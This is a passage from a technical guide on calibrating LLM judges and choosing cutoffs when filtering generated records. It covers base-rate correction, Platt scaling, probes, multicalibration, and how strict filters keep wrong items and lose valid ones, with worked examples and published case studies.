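A shift in one sentence's rewards can also change which records a top-40% filter keeps, by moving that sentence's records above or below those of other sentences. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied this kind of selection with six reward models and two sets of answers that people had rated for helpfulness. For each model, they chose a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in half of the first set. The same cutoffs kept 26–35% of the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46–60% of the second set. Three of the models were trained on ratings rather than pairs, so the free constant can't be the only cause.

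In practice, the constants that reward models learn seem to carry some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average reward, estimated from separate answers, which left the order of answers within each prompt unchanged. But the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

They also trained small models with and without a loss term that ties a prompt's average reward to its average human rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model without the term was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the model with it selected answers from the whole pool that were rated 0.12 points higher. A team that picks a reward model by its accuracy on pairs could therefore choose the worse filter.

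### Correcting for a different base rate

A judge that outputs probabilities can be calibrated on its training data but miscalibrated on real data if the proportion of good steps differs. Developers often balance the training set, as He and colleagues did with StepRM. If half of the training steps are good and half are bad, the judge's probabilities suit data with the same mix.

The correction is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a step is good divided by the probability that it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a particular step are the base rate's odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, or how many times likelier that evidence is for a good step than for a bad one. Changing the base rate changes only the first factor:

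corrected odds = judge's odds × (odds of the real base rate / odds of the training base rate)

Suppose a judge trained on equal numbers of good and bad steps gives a new step a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9. If only 20% of real steps are good, the odds that a real step is good are 0.25, compared with 1 in the training set. The corrected odds are therefore 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%.

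| Judge's score after balanced training | If 20% of real steps are good | If 80% are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

For a 90% chance that a step is good, a team would need a score of at least 0.973 on the poor data but only 0.69 on the good data.

Multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to the log-odds, so the correction doesn't change the order of the steps. When the training mix is unknown, a team can fit the constant instead. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a study of medical triage, adjusts the constant until the average score on a labelled pilot sample equals the share of positive cases in that sample.

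The correction assumes that only the proportion of good and bad steps has changed, and that good and bad steps each still look as they did in training. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) states this condition formally. It may fail for extraction if the new texts are harder, because harder texts may lead to new kinds of mistakes as well as more mistakes.

Base rates also matter when choosing records for people to label. A sample with extra wrong records is useful for testing agreement, but a correction fitted to it without adjustment gives misleading probabilities. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that fitted calibration is sensitive to the mix of valid and wrong items in the labelled sample, unlike methods that use only the judge's accept rates for each type. A team that knows the real base rate can use the odds formula to adjust for the extra wrong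 records.

### How overconfident judges are

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Each judge chose an answer and stated its confidence. These are five of the results:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
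| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The weaker judges were generally more overconfident, mainly because their confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell. The lowest accuracies are below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers, probably because the scoring counts other outcomes, such as ties, as failures too. This would enlarge the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

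These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists in newer ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that 15 leading models stated in their answers. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Several models had reasonable accuracy but worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline.

A team can also take the judge's confidence from its token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares this method with stated confidence on 490 pairs of answers, A and B. In one test, the judge stated the probability that A was better. In the other, Landesberg calculated it from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". The table compares both probabilities with how often A was actually better.

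| Range of probabilities | Stated: average | Stated: A better | Token: average | Token: A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages weight each range equally. Most of the token probabilities fell in the two outer ranges, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so an ordinary ECE would probably be above 0.27. Landesberg's explanation is that a model asked for only "A" or "B" becomes very confident in its choice, even when the choice is wrong.

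Stated probabilities aren't always better calibrated than token probabilities. In the JudgeBench study, GPT-4o's ECE was lower for stated confidence than for token probabilities (0.39 against 0.45), but Mistral-Nemo's was higher (0.74 against 0.65). Token probabilities can still be useful when they're poorly calibrated. Wang and colleagues found that averaging over them helped a judge pick the answer people preferred, which requires only ranking the answers well.

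### Reading confidence from inside the judge

With an open model, a team can inspect the judge's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict from these numbers whether the judge's verdict was right. The probe multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Training minimises the Brier score and leaves the judge unchanged.

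The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for two judges, comparing the probe with stated confidence and with the share of ten repeated runs that gave the most common verdict. The probes were trained on separate examples from the first dataset and were not trained on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Judge | Stated | Ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
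| PPE Correctness | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

If the judge makes the same mistake in all ten runs, the ten-run method gives that mistake full confidence. The probe is much better on the first two datasets and takes about a tenth of the computation.

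The probe does worse on RewardBench, where the questions are easier and the judges are usually right. The judges' high stated confidence happens to be justified there, while the probe's estimates are too low. The probe learned from harder questions, on which the judges made more mistakes, so a change in base rate would produce this pattern. Radharapu and colleagues argue that such caution is suitable when false accepts are harmful. In a filter with a fixed cutoff, it would also cause more false rejects.

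### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A team that can't see inside its judge can still correct the scores afterwards, using records that people have labelled. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, a and b:

corrected score = σ(a × log-odds of the original score + b)

Fitting finds the values of a and b that make the labels most probable. If a is below 1, it pulls the scores towards the middle, which reduces overconfidence. Adding b shifts all the log-odds up or down, as the base rate correction does. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fixes b at zero.

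For the invented judge with 100 records, the best values are about a = 0.47 and b = −0.29. With these values, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.75, 0.80 becomes 0.59, 0.60 becomes 0.48, and 0.20 becomes 0.28. The new scores are close to the observed shares but don't match them exactly, because two parameters can't fit all four points.

Isotonic regression replaces each score with the observed share of valid records at that score, without assuming a formula, but never gives a higher original score a lower corrected one. In the invented example, the shares already rise with the score, so the method uses them directly. Suppose instead that 15 of the 30 records scored 0.80 were valid (50%) and 12 of the 20 scored 0.60 were (60%). The lower score would then have the higher share, so the method would merge the two groups and give all 50 records 27/50, or 0.54. Isotonic regression can follow any rising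 curve, but it needs more labels than Platt scaling and creates ties that a cutoff can't separate.

Platt scaling can work with few labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested judges on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with human-marked errors, and calibrated the step scores with 100 labelled solutions of about five steps each. The ECE of their own judge, which outputs a probability for each option directly, fell from 0.073 to 0.011. The ECE of a similar model whose probabilities came from its answer tokens fell from 0.211 to 0.015.

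The two judges look almost equally good by that measure, but their Brier scores after calibration were 0.041 and 0.058. Recalibration fixed the scale of both judges' scores, and the remaining difference came from how well each one separated good steps from bad. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the better judge.

### Whether a correction works in another domain

Labels for one kind of text would be more valuable if a correction fitted to them also worked on other kinds. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling to the same two judges' scores on mathematics answers and applied it unchanged to four other domains. The table shows the ECE before and after the correction.

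| Domain | FuturixAI judge | Token-probability judge |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Code | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

In every domain, the correction helped one judge and harmed the other. Even for the judge it helped, a correction based on 100 labels from the code domain did better than the mathematics correction, lowering the ECE to 0.090. The mathematics correction also failed on harder mathematics problems, where the judge's corrected scores averaged 0.28 although only 17% of a model's answers were right.

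Afrin and Shihab ran a broader test with 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, summaries and answers extracted from a passage. In each trial, they fitted a correction in one domain and measured whether it raised or lowered the Brier score in another. The main results cover 448 trials with eight small open models:

| Correction | Trials in which it made the Brier score worse |
|---|---|
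| Platt scaling from the other domain | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from the other domain | 13% |
| Base rate correction without labels | 49% |
| Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new domain | 9% |

The base rate correction estimated the new base rate from the unlabelled scores. It worked in simulations where only the base rate changed, so its failure here suggests that real domains differ in other ways too. Individual trials are noisy because each domain had only 40 items, but the advantage of a few local labels also held when a different model generated the answers.

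Platt scaling fitted on another domain helped better judges less because their scores needed less correction. For four stronger open models, it made the Brier score worse in 55% of trials.

No method can calibrate a judge's scores for a new domain without local labels or some assumption about that domain. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two new collections in which every record looks the same to the judge and gets the same score. In one, 25% of the records are valid, and in the other, 75%. Without labels, any method must give both the same corrected score, so it will be wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them.

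A team that recalibrates also has to choose its cutoff again. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on the other domains and left the cutoff at 0.5, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%.

### Calibrated on average but wrong for one type of record

Even with local labels, a judge may be calibrated overall but not for each type of record. Suppose it gives a score of 0.8 to 200 triples, 100 about visits to places and 100 about membership of groups. People find that 95 of the visits and 65 of the memberships are correct, which is 80% overall, so the ECE is zero. But the score is 0.15 too low for visits and 0.15 too high for memberships, which more often depend on inference. Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can fix this, because both give records with the same original score the same corrected score.

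Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within many groups at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to judges that compare two chat answers. The paper groups the comparisons by the order of the answers, their relative length, and whether either answer came from the judge's own model family. Within each group, it compares average confidence with the observed share in each range of scores and defines the group's bias as the largest of these gaps.

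The method, CallM, gives a correction program the judge's score and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. The program searches for kinds of comparison on which the scores are consistently too high or too low and adjusts those scores. In all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, CallM had lower group errors than methods that fit one correction to all the data. Compared with the judge's raw scores, it reduced these errors by a median of about 64% for order bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for model-family bias. Giving the program each comparison's group reduced the errors further.

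Because the adjustment uses more than the original score, it can change the order of the items. Here it also raised the accuracy of the verdicts by 4.6 percentage points on average.

An extraction team could group triples by relation type, document type or field. For a few common relations, fitting Platt scaling separately to each may be enough. Rare relations are harder, and the paper states that its guarantees weaken for rare groups. If people have labelled only 20 triples of some relation and 16 are valid, the observed share is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. That margin is too wide to show whether the relation is more like the visits or the memberships.

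## How a cutoff keeps wrong items and discards valid ones

Even a well-calibrated score estimates the chance that a record is valid, but a filter has to keep the record or discard it. Raising the cutoff removes more wrong records and more valid ones. How many of each it removes depends on the base rate and on how well the scores separate the two groups.

### Precision as the cutoff rises

The keep rate formula from the first section adds the valid records kept to the wrong ones kept. Precision is the valid part divided by that sum:

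precision = (accept rate for valid items × base rate) / keep rate

The same relation is simpler in odds, which here means the number of valid records for each wrong one:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (accept rate for valid items / accept rate for wrong items)

The judge in the first section's example accepts 90% of valid records and 30% of wrong ones, so the odds that a record is valid are 3 times higher after filtering. This gives 92% precision when 80% of the records are valid, but only 67% on a harder text where 40% are. Reaching 95% precision on the harder text would require multiplying the odds by 28.5, so a judge that accepts 90% of valid records could accept only about 3% of wrong ones.

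Raising the cutoff lowers both accept rates. The next table uses the miscalibrated judge from the previous section, which scored 100 invented records, 60 of them valid.

| Keep records scoring at least | Valid kept | Wrong kept | Precision | Valid lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (everything) | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 57 | 33 | 63% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 48 | 22 | 69% | 12 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 30 |

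The last increase in the cutoff discards 18 valid records to remove 12 wrong ones. Precision still rises, because the discarded group was 60% valid, compared with 69% for the whole set. No cutoff can raise precision above 75%, the share of valid records in the top-scoring group.

The best cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If p is the chance that a record is valid, keeping it does less expected harm than discarding it when:

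p > harm of a false accept / (harm of a false accept + harm of a false reject)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the filter should keep any group that is more than 50% valid, which means a cutoff of 0.80 in the example. If a false accept does twice as much harm as a false reject, the minimum rises to 67% and only the top group qualifies. These minimums apply to the observed share of valid items in each group, not to the judge's raw scores. Applying the 50% minimum to raw scores would also keep the group scored 0.60, which is only 45% valid.

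If a judge outputs a probability, the cutoff can be changed without retraining the model to trade precision against the loss of valid items. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a labelling system at LinkedIn that compares the probability of "yes" with a cutoff. The default cutoff is 0.5, and the team picks the value on validation data.

*Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) automates the choice of cutoff for a system in which a cheap model accepts the documents it classifies with high confidence and passes the rest to a more expensive one. For each candidate cutoff, the method divides the accepted documents in a small labelled sample into score ranges and estimates the error rate in each range. It then counts the unlabelled documents in each range to forecast the errors in the full collection, and chooses the cutoff that meets the accuracy target with the fewest calls to the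 expensive model. Counting by range matters because the full collection may contain a higher proportion of borderline documents than the sample.

### When every step must pass

Many filters keep a record only if all its steps pass. Suppose a record has five steps, and the judge passes each valid step 95% of the time and each wrong step 25% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, their probabilities multiply:

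- a fully valid record passes with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%
- a record with one wrong step passes with probability 0.95⁴ × 0.25, or about 20%

If 600 of 1,000 records are fully valid and the other 400 have one wrong step each, the filter gives these results:

| | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Fully valid | 464 | 136 |
| One wrong step | 81 | 319 |

About 85% of the kept records are valid. The filter also discards nearly a quarter of the valid records, even though the judge passes 95% of valid steps.

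With ten steps, the filter keeps about 60% of valid records and about 16% of records with one wrong step. If the base rate stays at 60%, precision is still 85%, because the filter keeps valid records 3.8 times as often (0.95 / 0.25) for any number of steps. Dividing the same work into more steps therefore discards more valid records without making the kept set cleaner, unless the smaller steps make mistakes easier to see.

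Independence here means that, once we know which steps are valid, the judge's verdict on one step gives no information about its verdict on another. Without that assumption, the rates for single steps only set limits. Between 75% and 95% of valid records would survive: 75% if every wrongly rejected step is in a different record, and 95% if they are all in the same 5% of records. For records with one wrong step, between 5% and 25% would survive. Precision could range from 82% to 97%.

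The assumption that verdicts are independent fails badly when one mistake appears in several steps. In the King Wu example, the generator's false inference about the king's attitude affected the last three of the five steps. If the verdicts were independent, such a record would pass with probability 0.95² × 0.25³, or 1.4%. But a judge that accepts the inference in the third step will probably accept it in the fourth and fifth. If it always does, the probability is 0.95² × 0.25, or 23%. If all the wrong records were of this kind, 84% of the kept set would be valid, compared with the 99% calculated by assuming independence.

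Real judges' errors cluster. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers for ten required points each. It marked 10.4% of missing points as present and 0.1% of present points as missing. The number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, whereas independent errors would have given 0.47. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors.

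The same experiment shows how a pass mark can magnify small errors. The judge was wrong about fewer than 5% of individual points, but raising the pass mark from four points to six increased the share of wrong pass/fail decisions from 4% to 10%. The average answer contained between five and six points, so many answers were close enough to the higher pass mark for one mistake to change the result.

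A second judge doesn't necessarily help. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, generated pairs of customer-service conversations in which one was supposed to be better than the other. Two judges from different developers checked each pair in turn, and either could reject it. Annotators labelled 150 unfiltered pairs, and the published percentages give these counts:

| | Right label | Wrong label | Precision |
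|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| After the first judge | 96 | 18 | 84% |
| After both judges | 88 | 16 | 85% |

The first judge removed 22 of the 40 wrong pairs. The second removed only 2 of the remaining 18, along with 8 correct pairs. If it had removed half of the 18, precision would have been about 91%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the two judges usually accept the same wrong pairs.

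Strict rules can also discard a great deal of valid material. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, extracted individual facts from financial, legal and patent documents and used them to write test questions. GPT-5 Nano checked the facts and then the questions, and discarded any question that failed one of five checks. Eight researchers reviewed equal numbers of kept and discarded items:

| | Wrong, of 120 kept | Valid, of 120 discarded |
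|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | 8 | 51 |
| Questions | 12 | 59 |

Of the 240 questions the filter kept, 20 (8.3%) were wrong. Cho and Lee report this as 4.2% because they divide by all 480 reviewed questions, half of which the filter had discarded. Nearly half of the discarded questions were valid. Because the reviewers saw equal numbers of kept and discarded questions, the share of all valid questions lost has to be calculated from the keep rate. It would be 35% if the filter keeps half of the questions and 12% if it keeps 80%. Cho and Lee accept such losses because they think a flawed question damages a benchmark more than a missing one.

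### Filtering the steps of a web agent

To build their WebSTAR dataset, He and colleagues filtered computer-use steps using o4-mini's scores from 0 to 10. Their filter is one of the few with published figures for human agreement, repeated grading and several cutoffs. An OpenAI model first attempted 1,326 tasks on live websites 16 times each. GPT-4o judged which attempts had succeeded, leaving 13,338 attempts with about 267,000 steps. Even in these successful attempts, o4-mini scored more than half of the steps below 5.

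The filter selects steps that score above 5, and the student model learns to imitate only those. The other steps stay in the training examples as context, so the student can learn a correction from an example that includes the original mistake.

To check the grader, He and colleagues scored 100 random steps themselves:

| | o4-mini: 5 or above | o4-mini: below 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: 5 or above** | 36 | 16 | 52 |
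| **People: below 5** | 11 | 37 | 48 |
| **Total** | 47 | 53 | 100 |

If human scores are taken as correct, the filter kept 47 steps, of which 11 were wrong (23%), and discarded 16 of the 52 valid ones (31%). It raised the share of valid steps from 52% to 77%. With so few steps, both error rates have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The table behind these figures counts a score of 5 as a pass, but the filter the researchers used requires a score above 5. The text describes the comparison differently, as both scores being above 5 or both below it, which doesn't account for a score of 5. With the same human verdicts, the actual filter would keep at most 11 wrong steps from this sample and discard at least 16 valid ones. The difference from the table depends on how many steps o4-mini scored exactly 5.

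The grading instructions make a single point matter more than usual on this scale. An action that misses its target or doesn't help must score 5 or less, while a fully correct and useful one must score above 5. But if any alternative is strictly better, the score can't exceed 6, so a correct action with a better alternative should score exactly 6. Raising the cutoff from "above 5" to "above 6" therefore narrows the selection from all correct steps to only those with no better alternative.

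The researchers also had o4-mini grade 230 steps five times each. Scores for the same step varied by 0.81 points on average, and the median standard deviation was 0.49. The researchers describe the grader as generally stable, which is fair for steps far from the cutoff. But a step graded 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5 also has a standard deviation of 0.49, and a filter that keeps a 6 and rejects a 5 would reject that step two times in five if it graded it only once.

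To choose the cutoff, they selected 100,000 steps at each of five values and trained a 7B student on each set. The table shows how many WebVoyager tasks each student completed.

| Cutoff | At the first attempt | At least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 40.2% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 64.2% |
| 6 | 41.3% | 64.2% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 62.7% |

Only the cutoff of 2 is clearly worse. The margin of error for the 7B student's main result on this test is about 4 points, so the first-attempt results don't show which cutoff between 4 and 8 is best. Using the same number of steps for each cutoff isolates the effect of quality, but it hides the main drawback of a high cutoff, which is that fewer steps pass and the team has to run more attempts to collect 100,000. He et al. give this as a reason for choosing 5.

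The paper reports that most disagreements arose when o4-mini penalised exploratory steps that weren't wrong, and that the prompt was made strict on purpose to favour goal-directed actions. This is a systematic preference, even if it does no harm, yet the paper concludes that the scores show no systematic bias that would undermine the filter. The human check doesn't settle the question, because it found 16 verdicts that were too strict and 11 that were too lenient, a split that chance alone would often produce. A better test would compare the share of valid exploratory steps that the filter discards with the share of other valid steps it discards.

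The claim is easier to defend if it is about usefulness for training, since student models trained on the filtered steps did better. The researchers had revised the prompt many times with that result in mind. A filter could still improve the average result while leaving the student model with too few examples of exploring an unfamiliar website.

### Filtering entity labels in Luxembourgish

Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, filtered data from a task closer to an extraction step. The task was to label people, organisations, places, dates and other names in Luxembourgish sentences. A program followed the links in Wikipedia articles to Wikidata, a database that records what kind of thing each article is about, and turned this information into labels. A small language model and a search for date patterns then added labels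 that the links had missed. This produced 74,710 candidate sentences, some with wrong, missing or incomplete labels.

An LLM judge read the sentences in batches of 20 and gave each one a 1 (keep) or a 0 (discard). To get a 1, a sentence needed correct labels on exactly the right words and no unlabelled names. The final dataset, JudgeWEL, contains 28,866 sentences, or 39% of the candidates. Plum and colleagues say they deliberately accepted the loss of valid sentences to make the rest more consistent, because they already had more than enough material.

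To choose the judge, they had two native speakers assess 500 sentences under the same instructions and agree on a final verdict for each. These are the judges' errors against those verdicts:

| Judge | Errors in 500 sentences | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 95 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 133 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 138 | 0.45 |
| Command A | 151 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 264 | −0.05 |
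| Gemma 3 27B | 323 | −0.29 |

The two annotators disagreed on 86 sentences before their discussion, so GPT-5 came close to human consistency. GPT-5-mini gave the same verdicts as GPT-5 and cost about $25 for the whole collection, compared with an estimated $180 for GPT-5. Random guessing would produce about 250 errors, and Gemma did worse than that, with only 35% of its recommendations correct.

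The number of errors doesn't reveal how many were false accepts, but the keep rate helps. As shares of all candidates, the two kinds of error are related by:

false rejects − false accepts = base rate − keep rate

If the judge was wrong about 19% of all the candidates, as it was in the sample, the wrong items it kept and the valid ones it discarded together make up 19% of the total. The base rate is still unknown, though the paper contains two clues. Plum and colleagues added 182 of the 500 sentences (36%) to their test set as high-quality examples. But the agreement and kappa figures for every judge imply chance agreement of about 50%, as expected if people had approved about half of the sentences.

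| | If 50% of candidates were valid | If 36% were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the kept set | 90% | 73% |
| Share of valid sentences lost | 30% | 23% |

Both estimates assume that the 500 sentences resemble the rest. The filter probably discarded about a quarter of the valid sentences or somewhat more, which fits the stated policy. It is less clear whether the policy achieved its purpose, because the share of wrong sentences in the kept set could be one in ten or more than one in four.

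A judge that outputs only 1 or 0 also leaves no cutoff to adjust, so the balance between keeping wrong items and discarding valid ones depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. If the team had recorded the probability of a 1, it could have used the 500 human verdicts to choose a cutoff.

### Keeping only perfect scores

The *DKL* study filtered question-and-answer pairs with the strictest possible cutoff on a ten-point scale, a score of 10. Llama 3.1 70B rated each pair on accuracy (up to 3 points), relevance (2), clarity (2) and usefulness (3), so a pair passed only if it got full marks on all four.

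In a sample of 100 pairs, people marked 24 as ill-formed because they were vague, incomplete or dependent on missing context. The filter's removal rate of about 71% therefore corresponds to 17 pairs, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Assuming the same rate for both books, the human counts give a rough estimate of what the filter did to the full set:

| | First book | Second book |
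|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 425 | 2,269 |
| Pairs kept | 313 | 1,554 |
| Ill-formed pairs in a human sample of 50 | 9 | 15 |
| Estimated ill-formed share after filtering | 7% | 13% |
| Estimated share of sound pairs lost | 17% | 15% |

For the first book, the filter removed 112 pairs, of which an estimated 58, more than half, were sound and 54 were ill-formed. It reduced the share of ill-formed pairs from 18% to about 7%.

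Some of these losses may come from the rubric. The instructions define usefulness as "value for model learning", but *DKL* applied the filter to test questions, which weren't meant for training. A clear and correct question about a minor detail could score 2 out of 3 for usefulness, reach a total of 9 and be discarded. The cutoff is already 10, the top of the scale, so a team that wanted a cleaner set would need a different rubric or a better judge.

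### Ties and flips at the cutoff

A whole-number scale allows few cutoffs, because records with the same score are kept or discarded together. Suppose 20% of records score 10 and another 30% score 9. A team that wants the top 30% must keep either 20% or 50%, unless it chooses among the 9s at random. Shared scores also make it important whether the team keeps records "above" the cutoff or "at or above" it. With a cutoff of 9, that choice affects 30% of the records, whereas on a continuous scale hardly any would fall exactly on the cutoff.

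LLM judges make the problem worse by using only part of the scale. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), a study of academic papers, argues that scores clustered in a narrow range reflect only large differences in quality. Asking for a finer scale doesn't necessarily help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found that judges agreed most closely with people on a 0-to-5 scale.

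Averaging over the probabilities of the possible scores, as described earlier, separates most ties. But a cutoff chosen for whole-number scores may not suit the averages. For example, a record whose most likely score is 8 but whose average is 7.6 would pass a cutoff of 8 with whole-number scoring and fail it with averaging.

Flips happen when random variation moves a record across the cutoff between runs. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models a judge as having a noisy impression of an item's quality, which it sorts into bands to produce a whole-number score. In the usual form of this model:

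P(item reaches the cutoff) = σ(a × (item's quality − quality at the cutoff))

Quality is on a scale where the standard deviation across items is 1, and a higher value of a means less noise. With an invented judge for which a = 4, the chances are:

| Item's quality above the cutoff | Chance of passing | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 21% |
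| 1 | 98% | 4% |

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a model called Jev five times on rubric items for chemistry answers. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and every verdict that changed had an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 cutoff. An ordinary LLM judge in the same study gave the same verdict twice on only 71 of 82 items.

Some judges change their verdicts much more often than others. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. Almost all of the difference arose because Sonnet's verdicts varied on more items. On close calls, the two models' verdicts were about equally inconsistent.

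Verdict flips between gradings affect which records are kept more than the average quality of the kept set, since they mostly exchange one borderline record for another. Fewer verdicts flip when the cutoff is in a score range with few records. Flips do lower quality when a program regrades rejected records and keeps any that eventually pass. For example, if 60% of records are valid, and the judge passes valid ones 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, one grading gives a precision of 87%. With up to three tries and independent verdicts, nearly every valid record passes, but so do 49% of the wrong ones, and precision falls to 75%.

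Generating a new record after each rejection is safer than regrading the old one, because the new record may be better. But the items that need retries are the hardest ones. Chang and colleagues gave rejected items up to two further attempts, which added 230 pairs to the 770 that passed the first time. The keep rate fell from 68% on the first attempt to 45% on the second and 36% on the third. Their human check covered only first attempts, so the 85% precision it found may overstate the precision of the pairs added later.

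### Which valid records the filter loses

A filter that requires every label to pass discards long valid records more often than short ones. If the judge passes 95% of correct labels, a valid sentence with one label survives 95% of the time, but one with six labels survives only 74% of the time. A filter like the one for JudgeWEL would therefore tend to favour short, simple sentences, even if the judge were equally accurate on every label.

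A cutoff can also discard valid records that are difficult, because a judge that can't follow a correct inference may reject it. *FLAMES* (2025), a study of generated mathematics problems, warns that quality filters may remove legitimate problems, especially harder ones. In the Chinese histories, the harder triples are those a reader has to infer, such as Zhang Yi's membership of Qin. A judge that gives higher scores to facts stated outright would keep the visit to Niesang and reject the membership.

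Such losses change the mix of relations in the data. Suppose 20% of valid triples express a relation that usually requires inference, and the filter accepts 60% of these and 90% of the others. The relation's share of valid triples falls from 20% before filtering to 14% after. Anyone who used the filtered data to compare how common relations are would get the wrong answer, even if every triple in it were true.

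*FaithLens* (2025), which trains a model to detect claims that a document doesn't support, first filters out examples with wrong labels or poor explanations. Because the remaining examples could be concentrated in a few tasks and kinds of error, it then groups similar ones and uses the groups to preserve variety. An extraction team could check for similar concentration by comparing keep rates across relation types and record lengths. A low keep rate for one relation could mean that the filter is unfair to it or that the generator makes more mistakes there. Reading a sample of the rejected triples would show which is true.

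## Systematic errors that a higher cutoff does not remove

A higher cutoff removes a wrong record only if the judge scored it lower than the valid ones. For some kinds of mistake, the judge scores wrong records at least as high as valid ones, and some get top scores.

In this invented example, 800 of 1,000 records are valid. The judge detects the errors in 140 of the 200 invalid records and tends to score those records low. It misses the errors in the other 60, so their scores are distributed like those of valid records.

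| Cutoff | Valid kept | Visible errors kept | Invisible errors kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 760 | 70 | 57 | 86% |
| Medium | 640 | 14 | 48 | 91% |
| High | 400 | 0 | 30 | 93% |
| Very high | 160 | 0 | 12 | 93% |

Once the cutoff has removed the errors the judge can detect, precision stays at 93%. The last increase in the cutoff discards 240 valid records without improving precision, because it removes valid records and the errors the judge cannot detect at the same rate.

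### Leniency

Some judges approve nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid, and experts labelled the comments written by six of the models.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but recognised fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts 91% of the time. Filtering with that judge would raise the share of valid comments only from 92.5% to 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%).

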